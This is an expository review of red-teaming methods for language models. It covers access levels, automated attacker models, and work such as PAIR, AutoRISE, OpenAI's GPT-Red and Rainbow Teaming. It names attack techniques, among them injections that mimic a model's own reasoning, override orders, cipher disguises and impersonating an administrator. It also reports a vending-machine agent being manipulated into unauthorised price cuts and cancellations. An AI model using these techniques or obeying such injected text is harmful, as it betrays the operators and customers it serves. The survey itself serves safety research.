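# Black-box red teaming of language models, and how it works with white-box analysis and manual jailbreaking

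## Three ways to test a language model

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to learn how it fails. Red teamers testing a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, look for inputs that lead it to do something its developers meant to prevent, such as explaining how to make a weapon, encouraging self-harm, or giving out a stranger's medical history. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, and many add filters, which are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs. The target model is the model under test together with any filters around it.

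Testers examine a target model in three main ways. Some use software to send it large numbers of inputs and judge it only by its replies (black-box testing). Some study the numbers inside the model while it runs (white-box analysis). Others try to get past its refusals by hand (manual jailbreaking). These testers are looking for jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model give help or content that its developers trained it to refuse. A jailbreak differs from a prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in material that the model processes for a user, such as a web page or an email.

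### Red teaming and benchmarks

*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna et al., 2024) traces the term "red teaming" to US military exercises of the 1960s, in which a "red team" played the Soviet Union. Computer security adopted the practice, and AI developers followed. A US executive order of 2023 defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", without specifying who does the testing, what they look for or what access they get. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha et al., 2024) compared six exercises, most of them run by AI companies, and found wide differences on all of these points. Some teams were made up of invited specialists, some of crowd workers or visitors to a hacking conference, and some of other language models. The organisers published specific examples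 of the harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases.

A safety benchmark is a fixed list of prompts with a fixed way of scoring the answers, so anyone can run it on several models and compare the totals. Verma and colleagues compare running a benchmark to running a program's existing tests, and red teaming to discovering bugs and writing new tests for them. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Microsoft's red team. The team wanted to know whether a new model could talk people into a scam, a danger too new for existing benchmarks to cover. They jailbroke the model and connected it to speech recognition and a synthetic voice, which gave them a working demonstration of an automated spoken scam.

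Fixed lists of attacks also make the systems tested on them look safer than they are. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates (the share of test cases in which the attack works) near zero. One of them, MetaSecAlign, is a model trained specially to resist prompt injection. Its reported rate was 2% on a benchmark's stock attacks, but the rate was 96% against a search program that adapted its attacks to the defence. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence and set no tight limit on computing power, so their results show that the defences can fail but are much less informative about how much effort an ordinary attacker would need.

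A benchmark run without failures is still some evidence that a model is safe, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much. Suppose a model fails on either a share *p* of prompts or half that share. After *n* independent prompts without a failure, the odds shift toward the lower failure rate by a factor of ((1 − *p*/2) / (1 − *p*))ⁿ. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a well-known set, that factor is almost 14 when *p* is 1% and about 1.3 when *p* is 0.1%. A prompt set of ordinary length therefore gives good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones, so testers need a method that actively searches for those. By the same reasoning, an attack that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models gives no evidence about which kind is being tested.

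### What the tester can see

The methods a tester can use depend on their access to the model. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three settings. In the most restricted, called black-box access, the tester can send any input but sees only the final output. Anyone using a public chat window has roughly this level of access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, points out that black-box tests work on any model, whatever its design, and that their results show the system's actual behaviour.

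White-box access, at the other end, lets the tester read and change the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and its activations (the intermediate values the model computes for a particular input). The tester can also compute gradients, which measure how much a chosen output would shift if part of the input or a weight changed slightly. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) lists what each level of access permits. Fixed test sets, hand-written attacks and searches without gradients need only black-box access. Gradient searches, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and the study of internal mechanisms need more.

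Grey-box access lies between the other two and gives the tester everything in black-box access plus some inside information. In the middle setting that Nasr and colleagues describe, the tester also sees the probability the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of one). Other testers can read the reasoning the model writes before its answer, see its filters' verdicts, or use a copy of the model without its safety training.

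Papers define grey-box access differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts access to the copy without safety training and to the raw reasoning as black-box, and begins grey-box access at token probabilities and filter verdicts. There is good reason to class all four as grey-box, because ordinary users usually have none of them and may be unable to trigger a failure that a tester found with their help.

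### Access is one question, automation another

Both black-box and white-box testing can be done by hand or automated. A person who types into a chat window has black-box access, and so does a program in which one language model, the attacker model, writes test cases for another. (A test case is one input or one scripted conversation.) Gradient search is also automated, but it needs white-box access. The best-known version, GCG, tunes a string of 20 tokens that the tester adds to a forbidden request. Nasr and colleagues count 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to tune one string.

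| | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By hand** | A person rewords a refused request in a chat window | A specialist questions a copy of the model without its safety training | A researcher examines the activations behind one odd answer |
| **Automated** | An attacker model writes test cases and revises them in light of the replies | A search program uses a filter's confidence score to choose its next input | A gradient search tunes a string of tokens until the refusal disappears |

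Nasr and colleagues worked in several of these cells. They ran a competition for more than 500 human attackers, who did better than the automated search in the tests that compared the two. They also gave the search program the confidence scores of four filters. It got past three of them more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time.

Some methods use both white-box and black-box access. A tester can compute a string on an open model, whose weights anyone can download, and then try it on a closed one. The tester needs only black-box access to the target, so Casper and colleagues list these transfer attacks among the things black-box access permits. Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) report in *Building Safe GenAI Applications* that a few gradient methods have shown promise when transferred to closed systems. But the strings these methods produce look like gibberish, and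 filters that flag improbable text commonly block them.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft doubt that gradient methods are worth the effort in most of their work. They report that basic techniques often did as well, and sometimes better, partly because a product has weak points outside the model too. Their judgement is useful evidence because it comes from experience with more than 100 products, but it can't replace a measured comparison.

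### One kind of request, tested three ways

To see what each method can find, suppose a company runs a general-purpose chatbot and forbids it to reveal private details, such as home addresses, phone numbers and diagnoses, about people who are not public figures. These details may be in the model's training data or in documents the company has connected to it.

The first tester uses an automated black-box method. An attacker model writes 3,000 requests that vary the kind of detail, the language, and the reason the user gives for asking. A judge, which may be a classifier, another language model or a person, marks each reply as a failure or not. The test finds 90 failing inputs, 60 of which ask for a phone number and cite a family emergency. The tester knows where the failures cluster and roughly how frequent they are in each group, but not why they happen. Some of the 90 may also be false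 alarms, since a phone number the model made up looks just like one it leaked.

A second tester works by hand for two days and finds one jailbreak, a six-turn conversation that gets the model to produce a home address for most of the names he tries. He finds it by reading each reply and adjusting his next message, and none of the 3,000 single requests resembles it. If it worked on nearly every request for private data, not just home addresses, it would count as a universal jailbreak. It is probably more dangerous to someone with a stalker than the whole list of 90, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary user would come across a leak by accident.

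The white-box analyst takes pairs of almost identical requests, one that the chatbot refused and one that it answered, and records the model's activations for both. Suppose she finds a pattern that appears when a request concerns a private person, and it also appears in the requests that the chatbot wrongly answered. Then the model's internal state does register the topic, and the fault lies somewhere between that and the refusal. If the pattern were missing from those requests, the model would more likely be failing to detect the topic, and the developers would need a different repair. The pattern is a clue, not yet a failure, and it may be a coincidence. To show that it matters, she has to strengthen or suppress it and see whether the refusals come and go with it.

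### Cheap tests first

The first tester's records contain many of the pairs of refused and answered requests that the analyst needed, and the jailbreaker could have started from the family emergencies. A test is "upstream" in this sense when testers run it early and use its results to decide what later methods examine. Broad automated black-box tests suit this role because they need no special access and each one costs little. Purpura and colleagues note that human testing is expensive, which limits the number and variety of test cases.

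Some developers already red team in rounds. Feffer and colleagues found that several organisations ran a single round, while others, including OpenAI with GPT-4 and Microsoft with Bing Chat, used early rounds to choose risk areas for closer study. *CART* (2026) automates this approach, starting with broad coverage and then using each result to help choose the next test. On every model with a baseline, it found more failures than a replay of fixed starting prompts did. This is evidence for letting early results guide later tests, but it compares only automated procedures, so it does not show whether early results would help a person or a white-box analyst.

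Findings can also go the other way. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, describes red teaming as often episodic, meaning that a team finds a weakness once but doesn't consistently check for it in later versions. The remedy is to turn the failure into a regression test, a fixed test that developers rerun on every new version. The six-turn conversation would make a good regression test.

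Starting with the cheap, broad tests could be a mistake. Feffer and colleagues describe human testers with limited time who kept probing the same risk area because harmful outputs were easy to get there. An automated search that aims for a high count of failures could also concentrate on one area, and then lead later testers to it. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) finds that current practice similarly favors risks that are easy to measure, matter for compliance or have caused public controversy. In the invented case, a team that followed only the list would have spent its days on phone numbers and might never have found the conversation in which the model gives away addresses.

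Other orders are possible. Microsoft's red team often explores an unfamiliar danger first, helps define it as a new category of harm, and then builds probes to measure it. The most direct way to find out whether the tests that take the fewest resources should come first would be to give two groups of testers the same hours and access, but give only one group the list of failures from those tests. Researchers would then count the failures each group finds that aren't already on the list.

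## How automated black-box methods write test cases

A broad automated test needs thousands of inputs. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind and New York University had a language model write them instead of people, using a three-step loop. An attacker model writes an input *x*. The target model replies with an output *y*. A classifier then scores the pair by estimating the probability *r*(*x*, *y*) that the reply is harmful, and the program keeps every input whose reply scores 0.5 or more.

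The loop needs only black-box access. Perez and colleagues assumed they couldn't see inside the target or the classifier, so a tester can use any chatbot and any method of detecting failures, including a few lines of code that search for social security numbers. They also wanted inputs in ordinary language, because the gibberish that gradient searches produce reveals little about what users will encounter.

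The target was a chatbot made from Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion weights. It was the plain model plus a written introduction on how to behave, so its failure rates are a poor guide to those of today's chatbots. The attacker was also Gopher. The classifier was a much smaller version of Gopher, trained on conversations in which paid workers had tried to provoke chatbots into offensive remarks.

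### Four ways to generate questions

Perez and colleagues compared four generators, each of which builds on the results of a simpler one.

In zero-shot generation, the attacker model gets an instruction but no examples. Here the prompt was the heading of a numbered list of questions to ask someone, and the model continued the list. The researchers sampled until they had 500,000 different questions. The heading didn't mention giving offence, so the questions were close to ordinary small talk.

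Stochastic few-shot generation adds five of the zero-shot questions to the prompt as examples. The program picks them at random, with probability proportional to e^(*r*/*T*), where *r* is the score of the question's reply and *T* is a setting that the researchers fixed at 0.1. A question whose reply scored 1 is therefore about 22,000 times as likely to be picked as one whose reply scored 0.

For supervised learning, the researchers trained the attacker further on the zero-shot questions that had produced offensive replies. They made only one pass through the data because longer training would have made the new questions less varied.

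Reinforcement learning starts from that trained attacker and lets it practise. It writes a question, receives a reward that depends on the reply, and shifts its weights so that questions with high rewards become more likely. The reward was

*R* = −log(1 − *r*(*x*, *y*))

or −3 if the output contained no question mark. The formula pays about 0.7 for a reply that the classifier scores at 0.5, and 4.6 for one that it scores at 0.99.

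An attacker trained on this reward alone could end up writing a single high-scoring question over and over. To prevent that, Perez and colleagues added a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the attacker's probabilities for the next token have moved from where they began. Training minimised

*α* × (KL penalty) + (1 − *α*) × (reinforcement-learning loss)

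where the second term falls as the expected reward rises. The researchers tried *α* at 0.4, 0.35 and 0.3. A lower value leaves the attacker freer to chase the reward.

### Difficulty, diversity and mode collapse

The zero-shot questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. To compare the generators with people, Perez and colleagues took the 2,598 opening questions that people had written for the dataset used to train the classifier, and the same number from each generator. Self-BLEU, in the last column, measures how much the questions in a set share phrases.

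| Who or what wrote the questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Self-BLEU (higher means more repetitive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 |
| Stochastic few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 |
| Supervised learning | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, *α* = 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, *α* = 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, *α* = 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 |
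| People | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 |

At the weakest penalty, the attacker model trained with reinforcement learning got an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". The chatbot tended to reply offensively when asked what it would do if nobody could see it, so training led the attacker to write variations on that question. This is an example of mode collapse, in which a generator that could produce many kinds of output settles on one or a few that score well.

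The reward leads to mode collapse because the attacker gets as much for the hundredth question about invisibility as for the first, and nothing extra for finding a different weakness. Only the KL penalty counteracts this, and an idealised calculation suggests why a small cut in the penalty reduced diversity so much. If training reached the exact optimum of the formula above, the attacker would multiply each question's starting probability by (1 − *r*) raised to the power −(1 − *α*)/*α*, up to a constant. With *α* at 0.4, a question that scores 0.99 would gain about 350 times as much as one that scores 0.5. With *α* at 0.3, it would gain about 9,200 times as much. Real training doesn't reach this optimum, but cutting the penalty strengthens the pull toward the top-scoring question in the same way.

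A tester therefore has to decide how much variety to give up for difficulty, meaning how often the questions cause a failure. Zero-shot or few-shot questions suit a tester who wants coverage, although most of them cause no failure. Reinforcement learning is better for imitating a determined attacker, but a thousand failures may all expose the same weakness.

A small model can also serve as the attacker. Perez and colleagues repeated the zero-shot and few-shot tests with a version of Gopher one-fortieth the size. When they set *T* very low, so that nearly all the examples in the prompt were past failures, the small model's questions drew offensive replies 13.4% of the time and were less repetitive than the human ones. However, 36% of the small model's questions were now offensive themselves.

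### What people asked and what the models asked

About 36% of the human questions were also offensive, compared with 2.3% of those from zero-shot generation and up to about 19% of those from reinforcement learning. Perez and colleagues concluded that manual and automated red teaming are complementary because they focus on different failures.

Perez and colleagues found that inoffensive questions that got offensive replies made up 3.1% of both the zero-shot set and the human set. These questions accounted for about five-sixths of the failures in the zero-shot set, but only about a quarter in the human set. Most of the zero-shot failures therefore showed what a polite user might get, while most of the failures in the human set were offensive replies to offensive questions. Of the 100 noun phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies, 37 did not appear in the human dataset.

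The comparison is a little unfair to the people, who wrote their questions for other chatbots and couldn't adapt them to Gopher. Their questions missed problems that the attacker model found, but a person who spent a day testing Gopher might have found some of them.

The failures also helped the developers find ways to fix the chatbot. Perez and colleagues sorted the 18,444 failing questions into 100 clusters by wording. Questions in one cluster asked what the chatbot would do if there were no consequences, and it tended to accept the premise. A possible fix was to add training examples in which a speaker rejects the premise. The researchers also traced an offensive joke in the replies to 546 copies in the training data, which the developers could delete. They used the same method to look for leaked training data, misused contact details, bias against groups and conversations that become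 offensive.

### Rewarding variety

The KL penalty slows mode collapse, but it doesn't reward the attacker for trying anything new. Curiosity-driven red teaming (Hong and colleagues, 2024) added a bonus for questions that differ from earlier ones. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) identified two remaining faults. The attacker still received a higher reward for a reply with a harm score of 0.96 than for one with 0.83, although a tester would count both as failures. The bonus also depended on a question's average distance from all the attacker's earlier questions. As the history grew, each new question changed that average less, so the attacker could keep receiving the bonus by repeating one unusual question.

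DiveR-CT turns the harm score into a pass mark. Its training solves

maximise E[*D*(*x*)], subject to E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] ≥ *d*

where E stands for the average over the attacker's questions, *D* mainly rewards new wording and new meaning, and *d* is a threshold that the tester picks. The harm score has a weight that changes during training. It rises when the average falls short of *d* and drops again once the average is high enough, which leaves the attacker free to look for variety. To repair the bonus, Zhao and colleagues compared each question with only its 16 nearest neighbours in the history, so a repeated question immediately loses its value.

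They matched the methods by attack success rate and then compared how varied the wording of the successful attacks was, with higher scores meaning more variety. Plain reinforcement learning succeeded 88.5% of the time and scored 0.04 for variety. The curiosity method scored 0.57 at a success rate of 86.8%, and DiveR-CT scored 0.75 at 86.9%. When they lowered the threshold so that DiveR-CT succeeded 69% of the time, its variety score rose to 0.83. Lowering the threshold again, to a success rate of 49%, raised the score only to 0.84. At the high success rate, DiveR-CT's attacks were only slightly more varied in meaning than the curiosity method's, with average distances of 0.38 and 0.36.

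The target in the main experiment was a version of GPT-2, a very small model by current standards, and the strongest targets in the other tests had 7 or 8 billion weights, so the results are dated, like those for Gopher. But an attacker model can only learn to look for the kinds of failure that its classifier detects, and a bigger target wouldn't remove that limit. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues switched to a safety classifier that covered more topics, and DiveR-CT began to find cybersecurity attacks, which it had never produced before.

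### Rewriting a single request

The generators above produce many different questions, but PAIR, which Patrick Chao and colleagues introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, works on one forbidden request at a time. An attacker model writes a version of the request and uses the target's response to write the next version. Twenty queries are a tiny fraction of what a gradient search such as GCG needs.

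*AUTORISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) points out that PAIR needs no training but has to start again for every new target. PAIR can find new ways to ask for things on the tester's list of forbidden requests, but it won't add a danger that the tester forgot.

In OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), an automated attacker succeeded more often when it could see the result of each attempt before writing the next. The attacker, which had no special training for the task, tried to make a GPT-5-series model break its developer's instructions. It made either a set of independent attempts or the same number in sequence, with access to the earlier results. Success rose with the number of attempts in both conditions, but the sequential attacker did better for the same number of queries, especially when that number was large.

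### Searching over whole attack strategies

In PAIR and DiveR-CT, researchers write the attack procedure once, and it then searches for attacks. AutoRISE, which Gautam and his colleagues at Microsoft published in April 2026, searches for a better procedure. The procedure is a Python program that sets which attack techniques to use on each target and how to combine them. A coding agent (Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6) reads the results of the previous run, writes down a guess at why the attacks worked or failed, and edits the program to test the guess. A fixed evaluation system then runs the new program for five minutes and undoes the edit unless the score goes up.

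The score is

*S* = 0.6 × success + 0.1 × (diversity + novelty + categories covered + targets covered)

Success is the share of attempts that at least two of three judge models classify as harmful. Novelty measures how much the prompts differ from those of the last three rounds. A category of harm counts as covered only after three successes in it, so the agent doesn't get credit for a single lucky success.

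Gautam and colleagues tested whether the freedom to rewrite the program matters by running the agent for 30 rounds against GPT-4.1 under three sets of rules. When the agent could change only numbers, such as how often to use each technique, its success rate averaged 46% over the last 13 rounds. The average rose to 64% when it could also add written descriptions of new techniques, and to 79% when it could rewrite anything. The best single rounds of the last two versions were almost equal, at 83% and 85%, so the main benefit of full freedom was that the agent stayed near its best. They tested only one target model and say that stronger targets might widen or narrow the gap.

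They then turned the successful attacks from each of two longer runs into a list of 200 prompts. The first run had attacked four models with moderate resistance, and the second had attacked GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, which are harder to jailbreak. In the main result, prompts from the first list succeeded 40% of the time on average against five models that the agent had not attacked in either run, compared with 23% for the best of eight existing prompt sets.

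The list's success rate varied widely around this average. It was 88% on GPT-4.1-mini, a close relative of a model in the development run, and 65% on Phi-4-mini. It was 23% on Kimi-K2.5 and 21% on Grok 4, and at least one existing prompt set did better on each of those two models. On GPT-5.2 it was 3%. The second list, which came from the harder targets, had a lower average (36%) but transferred much better across families, with a success rate of at least 40% on every held-out model except GPT-5.2, where it was 8.5%.

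The 17 points also don't establish that AutoRISE is better than other search methods. The rival prompt sets were fixed lists, sent unchanged, whereas an adaptive attacker such as PAIR would have adjusted its prompts to each target. The three judge models that scored the comparison had also selected AutoRISE's 200 prompts from its earlier successes, so any quirks the judges share would favour AutoRISE.

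Together the runs cost $116, or roughly 7 cents per successful attack on the easier models and 29 cents on the harder ones, and took about 15 hours. A few techniques again produced most of the successes. In the easier run, three techniques accounted for 90% of them. In the harder run, the agent's original techniques stalled at a success rate of 1 to 2%. It then came up with one that disguised requests in a cipher and another that buried them under harmless examples, and these two produced 97% of that run's successes. The terms for diversity and coverage make up 40% of the score, but they reward varied text and topics, which an agent can produce while relying on the same underlying technique.

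### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

Perez and colleagues had suggested training an attacker and its target together so that each would improve the other. OpenAI did this on a very large scale with GPT-Red, which it announced in July 2026. GPT-Red looks mainly for prompt injections. Wallace and colleagues use this term broadly, to cover both instructions that a third party hides (indirect injections) and messages in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions (direct injections). The training also included some jailbreaks on topics such as self-harm and biological weapons.

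OpenAI trained GPT-Red, which began as a copy of GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, against a varied group of defender models that included OpenAI's most robust earlier ones. OpenAI took the tasks from material it already used to train agents in web browsing, email, coding and other work. In each round, the training program chose a task, a defender, a place to put the attack and a harmful goal, such as sending private data to an outside address. GPT-Red then drafted an attack in a file, tried it on the defender, studied the result and revised the draft, much as a person would. It could also write code to try many variants at once.

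After GPT-Red submitted its final version, automatic checks rejected the attack if it broke the scenario's rules, in which case GPT-Red received no reward. Otherwise, the program placed the attack in the defender's task and let the defender continue. GPT-Red received a reward if the attack reached its goal. The defender received one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so it couldn't do well by refusing everything. Training then updated both models' weights, so each faced a slightly different opponent in the next round. OpenAI used about as much computing power for this as for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models, and calls it the largest documented safety training run.

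Mode collapse also appeared in early GPT-Red experiments with only one defender, where the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. An attacker trained against defenders that didn't change became good at beating them, but it did worse against others and was more likely to collapse. OpenAI used many defenders with different strengths so that no single trick would beat them all. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders and tried each successful attack on the other eight, the attacks didn't always work, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each defender's weak points. GPT-Red gets much of its variety from this range of opponents, whereas DiveR-CT gets its variety from a term in the reward.

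The attacks also became more elaborate during training. At first GPT-Red wrote blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions. Later it wrote text in the style of the defender's private reasoning, which the defender treated as its own and acted on. Another group of researchers independently discovered this weakness at about the same time.

### What GPT-Red could see

GPT-Red could change one search result or other tool response, or a few unimportant files. It couldn't change the user's instruction files or how a tool worked. It usually had access to the user's latest message and the original text where its attack would go, and it could query the defender a limited number of times.

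GPT-Red had grey-box access to the defender, although Wallace and colleagues describe it as black-box. After a query, GPT-Red sometimes received the full record of what the defender did, and often the probabilities of the defender's tokens. Its success rates may therefore be higher than an outside attacker could reach. The tests also left out the extra safeguards that surround OpenAI's products.

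In one test, GPT-Red was closer to an outsider's position. An AI agent built by the company Andon Labs runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, where it sets prices, orders stock and talks to customers. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on, then attacked the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. It did this partly by posing as a trusted administrator. The test covered only one system, but it shows that attacks developed in a simulation can succeed against a live product.

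### GPT-Red's results against people and earlier models

To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios of a public prompt-injection competition held in late 2025, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red had not been trained on the scenarios or the goals. It found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, while the human competitors found one in 13%, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the post that accompanied the paper.

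Special training explains only part of that gap. Plain GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it wrote one attack per scenario without seeing the target's response. It did considerably better when it could test its drafts on the target, and GPT-Red did better still. A separate test against a coding agent suggests that the training helps most on harder tasks. Over ten data-theft tasks, the two models made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones after GPT-5.5 stopped making progress.

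In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran in 2025, people outperformed the automated search. GPT-Red later outperformed people, but in a restricted kind of contest where the organisers had fixed every scenario and goal in advance, leaving only the attack to be written. Wallace and colleagues warn that this result doesn't show GPT-Red is better than people in general, because people may think of situations or types of attack that GPT-Red would never produce.

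OpenAI reports that GPT-Red could break nearly every model it attacked, up to and including GPT-5.5. When Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from the training run on a series of older models, the earliest GPT-5 models failed up to nearly twice as often as later ones. Some of the improvement probably comes from attacks by GPT-Red's predecessors, which OpenAI had been adding to its training for about six months.

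OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The attacks that imitate a model's reasoning had worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but worked less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of the new model. GPT-Red's success rate in the rebuilt competition fell below 4%, and its direct injections succeeded 0.05% of the time.

These last figures are the most favourable available, because they come from the attacker whose output GPT-5.6 had trained on. Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 on attacks they had withheld from training, which were the strongest half of one set and some whole types of task. It resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these, depending on the group. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human attack from the 2025 competition, but those attacks were a fixed list written for older models, so they don't show how well it would resist someone who adapts.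 Once a developer has trained a model against one attacker, testers need a different attacker, or people, to find out which attacks still work.

### Where GPT-Red is weak

GPT-Red's main results all concern prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues say that it has had less training on jailbreaks, attacks that use images, and multi-turn conversations. There is therefore little evidence yet that GPT-Red would find a jailbreak like the invented six-turn conversation that revealed home addresses.

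Some of the method's successful attacks also don't reveal real failures in the model. One group exploits imprecise developer instructions or scoring code. For example, asking for a reply in Chinese can trigger a check for banned symbols even though the model has done nothing wrong.

All of these results come from OpenAI. The company keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases so that attackers can't use its skills, which also means outside researchers can't repeat the tests without OpenAI's help.

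## Spreading tests across content domains

An attacker model that is rewarded only for causing failures tends to stay with whatever subject works. But a company about to release a general-purpose chatbot needs to know about failures in every content domain, meaning every subject area where the chatbot could do harm, from weapons and fraud to medical advice and hate speech. Testers can cover these domains by listing harms and generating tests for each, by filling each cell of a grid with tests, or by rewarding the attacker for raising new topics.

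### Working down from a list of harms

*Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents a taxonomy of harms, arranged in levels from broad categories down to specific acts. Its eight categories are bias, crime, harm to oneself or others, unethical behaviour, environmental and social ethics, privacy, misinformation, and high-stakes professional advice. These divide into 71 axes, 274 buckets and 2,255 descriptors. Within crime, for instance, "cyber crimes" is an axis, "intellectual property" a bucket and "unlawful downloads" a descriptor. The researchers took the bias entries from an existing list of demographic terms. GPT-4 drafted the rest by analogy, and the researchers refined its drafts over repeated exchanges.

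A program then picks several descriptors, adds a few existing red-team questions as examples, and has GPT-3.5 write new questions to match. It adjusts which descriptors it picks based on what it has already produced, which keeps the set balanced. The researchers also wrote instructions for six ways of asking, including a direct question, a role play, a question with a false premise and a moral dilemma. The program produced 128,766 questions, with at least 11,000 in every category.

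Zhang and colleagues compared their self-harm questions with the 148 self-harm prompts in BeaverTails, an open dataset whose makers collected prompts first and labelled them afterwards. When the researchers relabelled the BeaverTails prompts with their own taxonomy, most fell under a few descriptors, such as suicide, and emotional harm was almost absent. Their own set had about 10,000 self-harm questions, spread evenly over the descriptors. However, the questions aren't spread quite evenly over harms, because some descriptors overlap. "Self-loathing" and "extreme self-loathing" are separate entries, as are "self-sabotage" and "engaging in self-sabotage", so those subjects get a double share.

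Zhang and colleagues put 24,250 of the questions to six open models and had GPT-3.5 rate the safety of each reply, on a scale they converted to 0–100. The models date from 2023, so the scores are out of date, but they show why a tester needs results by domain. Llama-2-7B-Chat had the best overall score, 87, with 96 on crime but only 78 on professional advice. Zephyr-7B-beta scored 76 overall and 66 on crime, yet it beat Llama on misinformation, 84 to 79. Each category had its own scoring instructions, so the scores are better for comparing models within a category than categories within a model.

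The method's main weakness is that it has no questions about harms missing from its taxonomy. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the taxonomy may not cover every malicious intention, and they invite others to add to it. They compared it with BeaverTails and found matches for 12 of the 14 categories and related entries for the other two, but this comparison could only reveal missing harms that another team had already listed. GPT-4 also drafted most of the entries, so the taxonomy probably leaves out harms that GPT-4 tends to miss. The questions test only what a model writes in ordinary language, not code or the actions of AI agents.

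### Filling a grid

A failure often depends on how someone asks as well as on the subject. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, therefore searched over both at once. Their grid has ten categories of harm on one side and ten attack styles on the other, which makes 100 cells, and each cell holds the most effective prompt found for it so far. The search repeats four steps:

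1. The program picks a prompt from the grid at random, along with a different cell as its destination. It favours destinations where the current prompt is weak.
2. An attacker model rewrites the prompt twice, once to fit the destination's category of harm and once to fit its attack style. A role play about planning a crime might become a misspelled request about fraud.
3. The program discards the new prompt if it is too similar to the one it came from.
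4. The target model answers the new prompt, and a judge model compares this reply with the reply to the prompt already in the cell. The prompt that drew the more harmful reply keeps the place.

Prompts move between cells because a trick that works for one harm may need only a small change to work for another. Samvelyan and colleagues tested this and found that the full method did better than two simpler versions, one that wrote every prompt from scratch and one that revised prompts only within their own cells.

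After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 judged 92% of the prompts in the grid successful against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against two less robust models. These figures are the share of cells in which the search ended with a working prompt, after an average of 20 rounds per cell, not the chance that a single attempt works, so they aren't comparable with the success rates of the generators described earlier.

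A full grid also doesn't prove that the target has 100 different weaknesses, because cells with different labels can hold nearly the same prompt. When the researchers turned off the similarity check in step 3, the success rate rose to 99%, but self-BLEU, which measures repeated phrasing, rose from 0.42 to 0.79. Even with the check on, the program compares a new prompt only with its parent, so near copies from different parents could still enter the grid.

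Samvelyan and colleagues then used 12 completed grids to train Llama 2-chat 7B to refuse. On 300 prompts from three other grids, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%. But when they ran the whole search again on the retrained model, it still succeeded in 39% of the cells. A developer who used only the 300 prompts as a regression test would have overestimated the model's safety.

Unlike a plain list of successful attacks, the grid shows which combinations the search tried and failed to break. But researchers choose the rows and columns before the search begins, so the search doesn't cover a harm that has no row. Each cell also keeps only one prompt, so a domain with five separate weaknesses can look the same as a domain with one.

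### Rewarding new topics

In *RedTopic*, Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2025) wanted an attacker that would choose its own topics and keep changing them. Earlier rewards for variety hadn't achieved this. In attacks on GPT-4o, an attacker trained with Perez and colleagues' reinforcement-learning method wrote mostly about hackers, and CALM, an attacker that gets a bonus for exploring unusual words, wrote mostly about assassins.

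Ding and colleagues measured topics with Llama Guard 3, a small classifier that flags unsafe text. Inside the classifier, each prompt and its reply become an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts about similar harms. The topic diversity of an attack *i* is

*D*(*i*) = 1 − (average of cos(*e*ᵢ, *e*ⱼ) over the *k* attacks *j* nearest to *i*)

where *e* is the embedding and cos, the cosine similarity, equals 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The researchers checked the measure on prompts whose topics they knew. Sets that used one template for many harmful topics scored between 0.11 and 0.15, and sets that used many templates for one topic scored between 0.03 and 0.05. A general measure of sentence meaning failed this test, since it gave two of the three single-topic sets the highest scores.

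To account for the query budget, they summed the topic diversity of all successful attacks and divided by the number of prompts sent (10,240). The result equals the attack success rate multiplied by the average topic diversity of the successful attacks.

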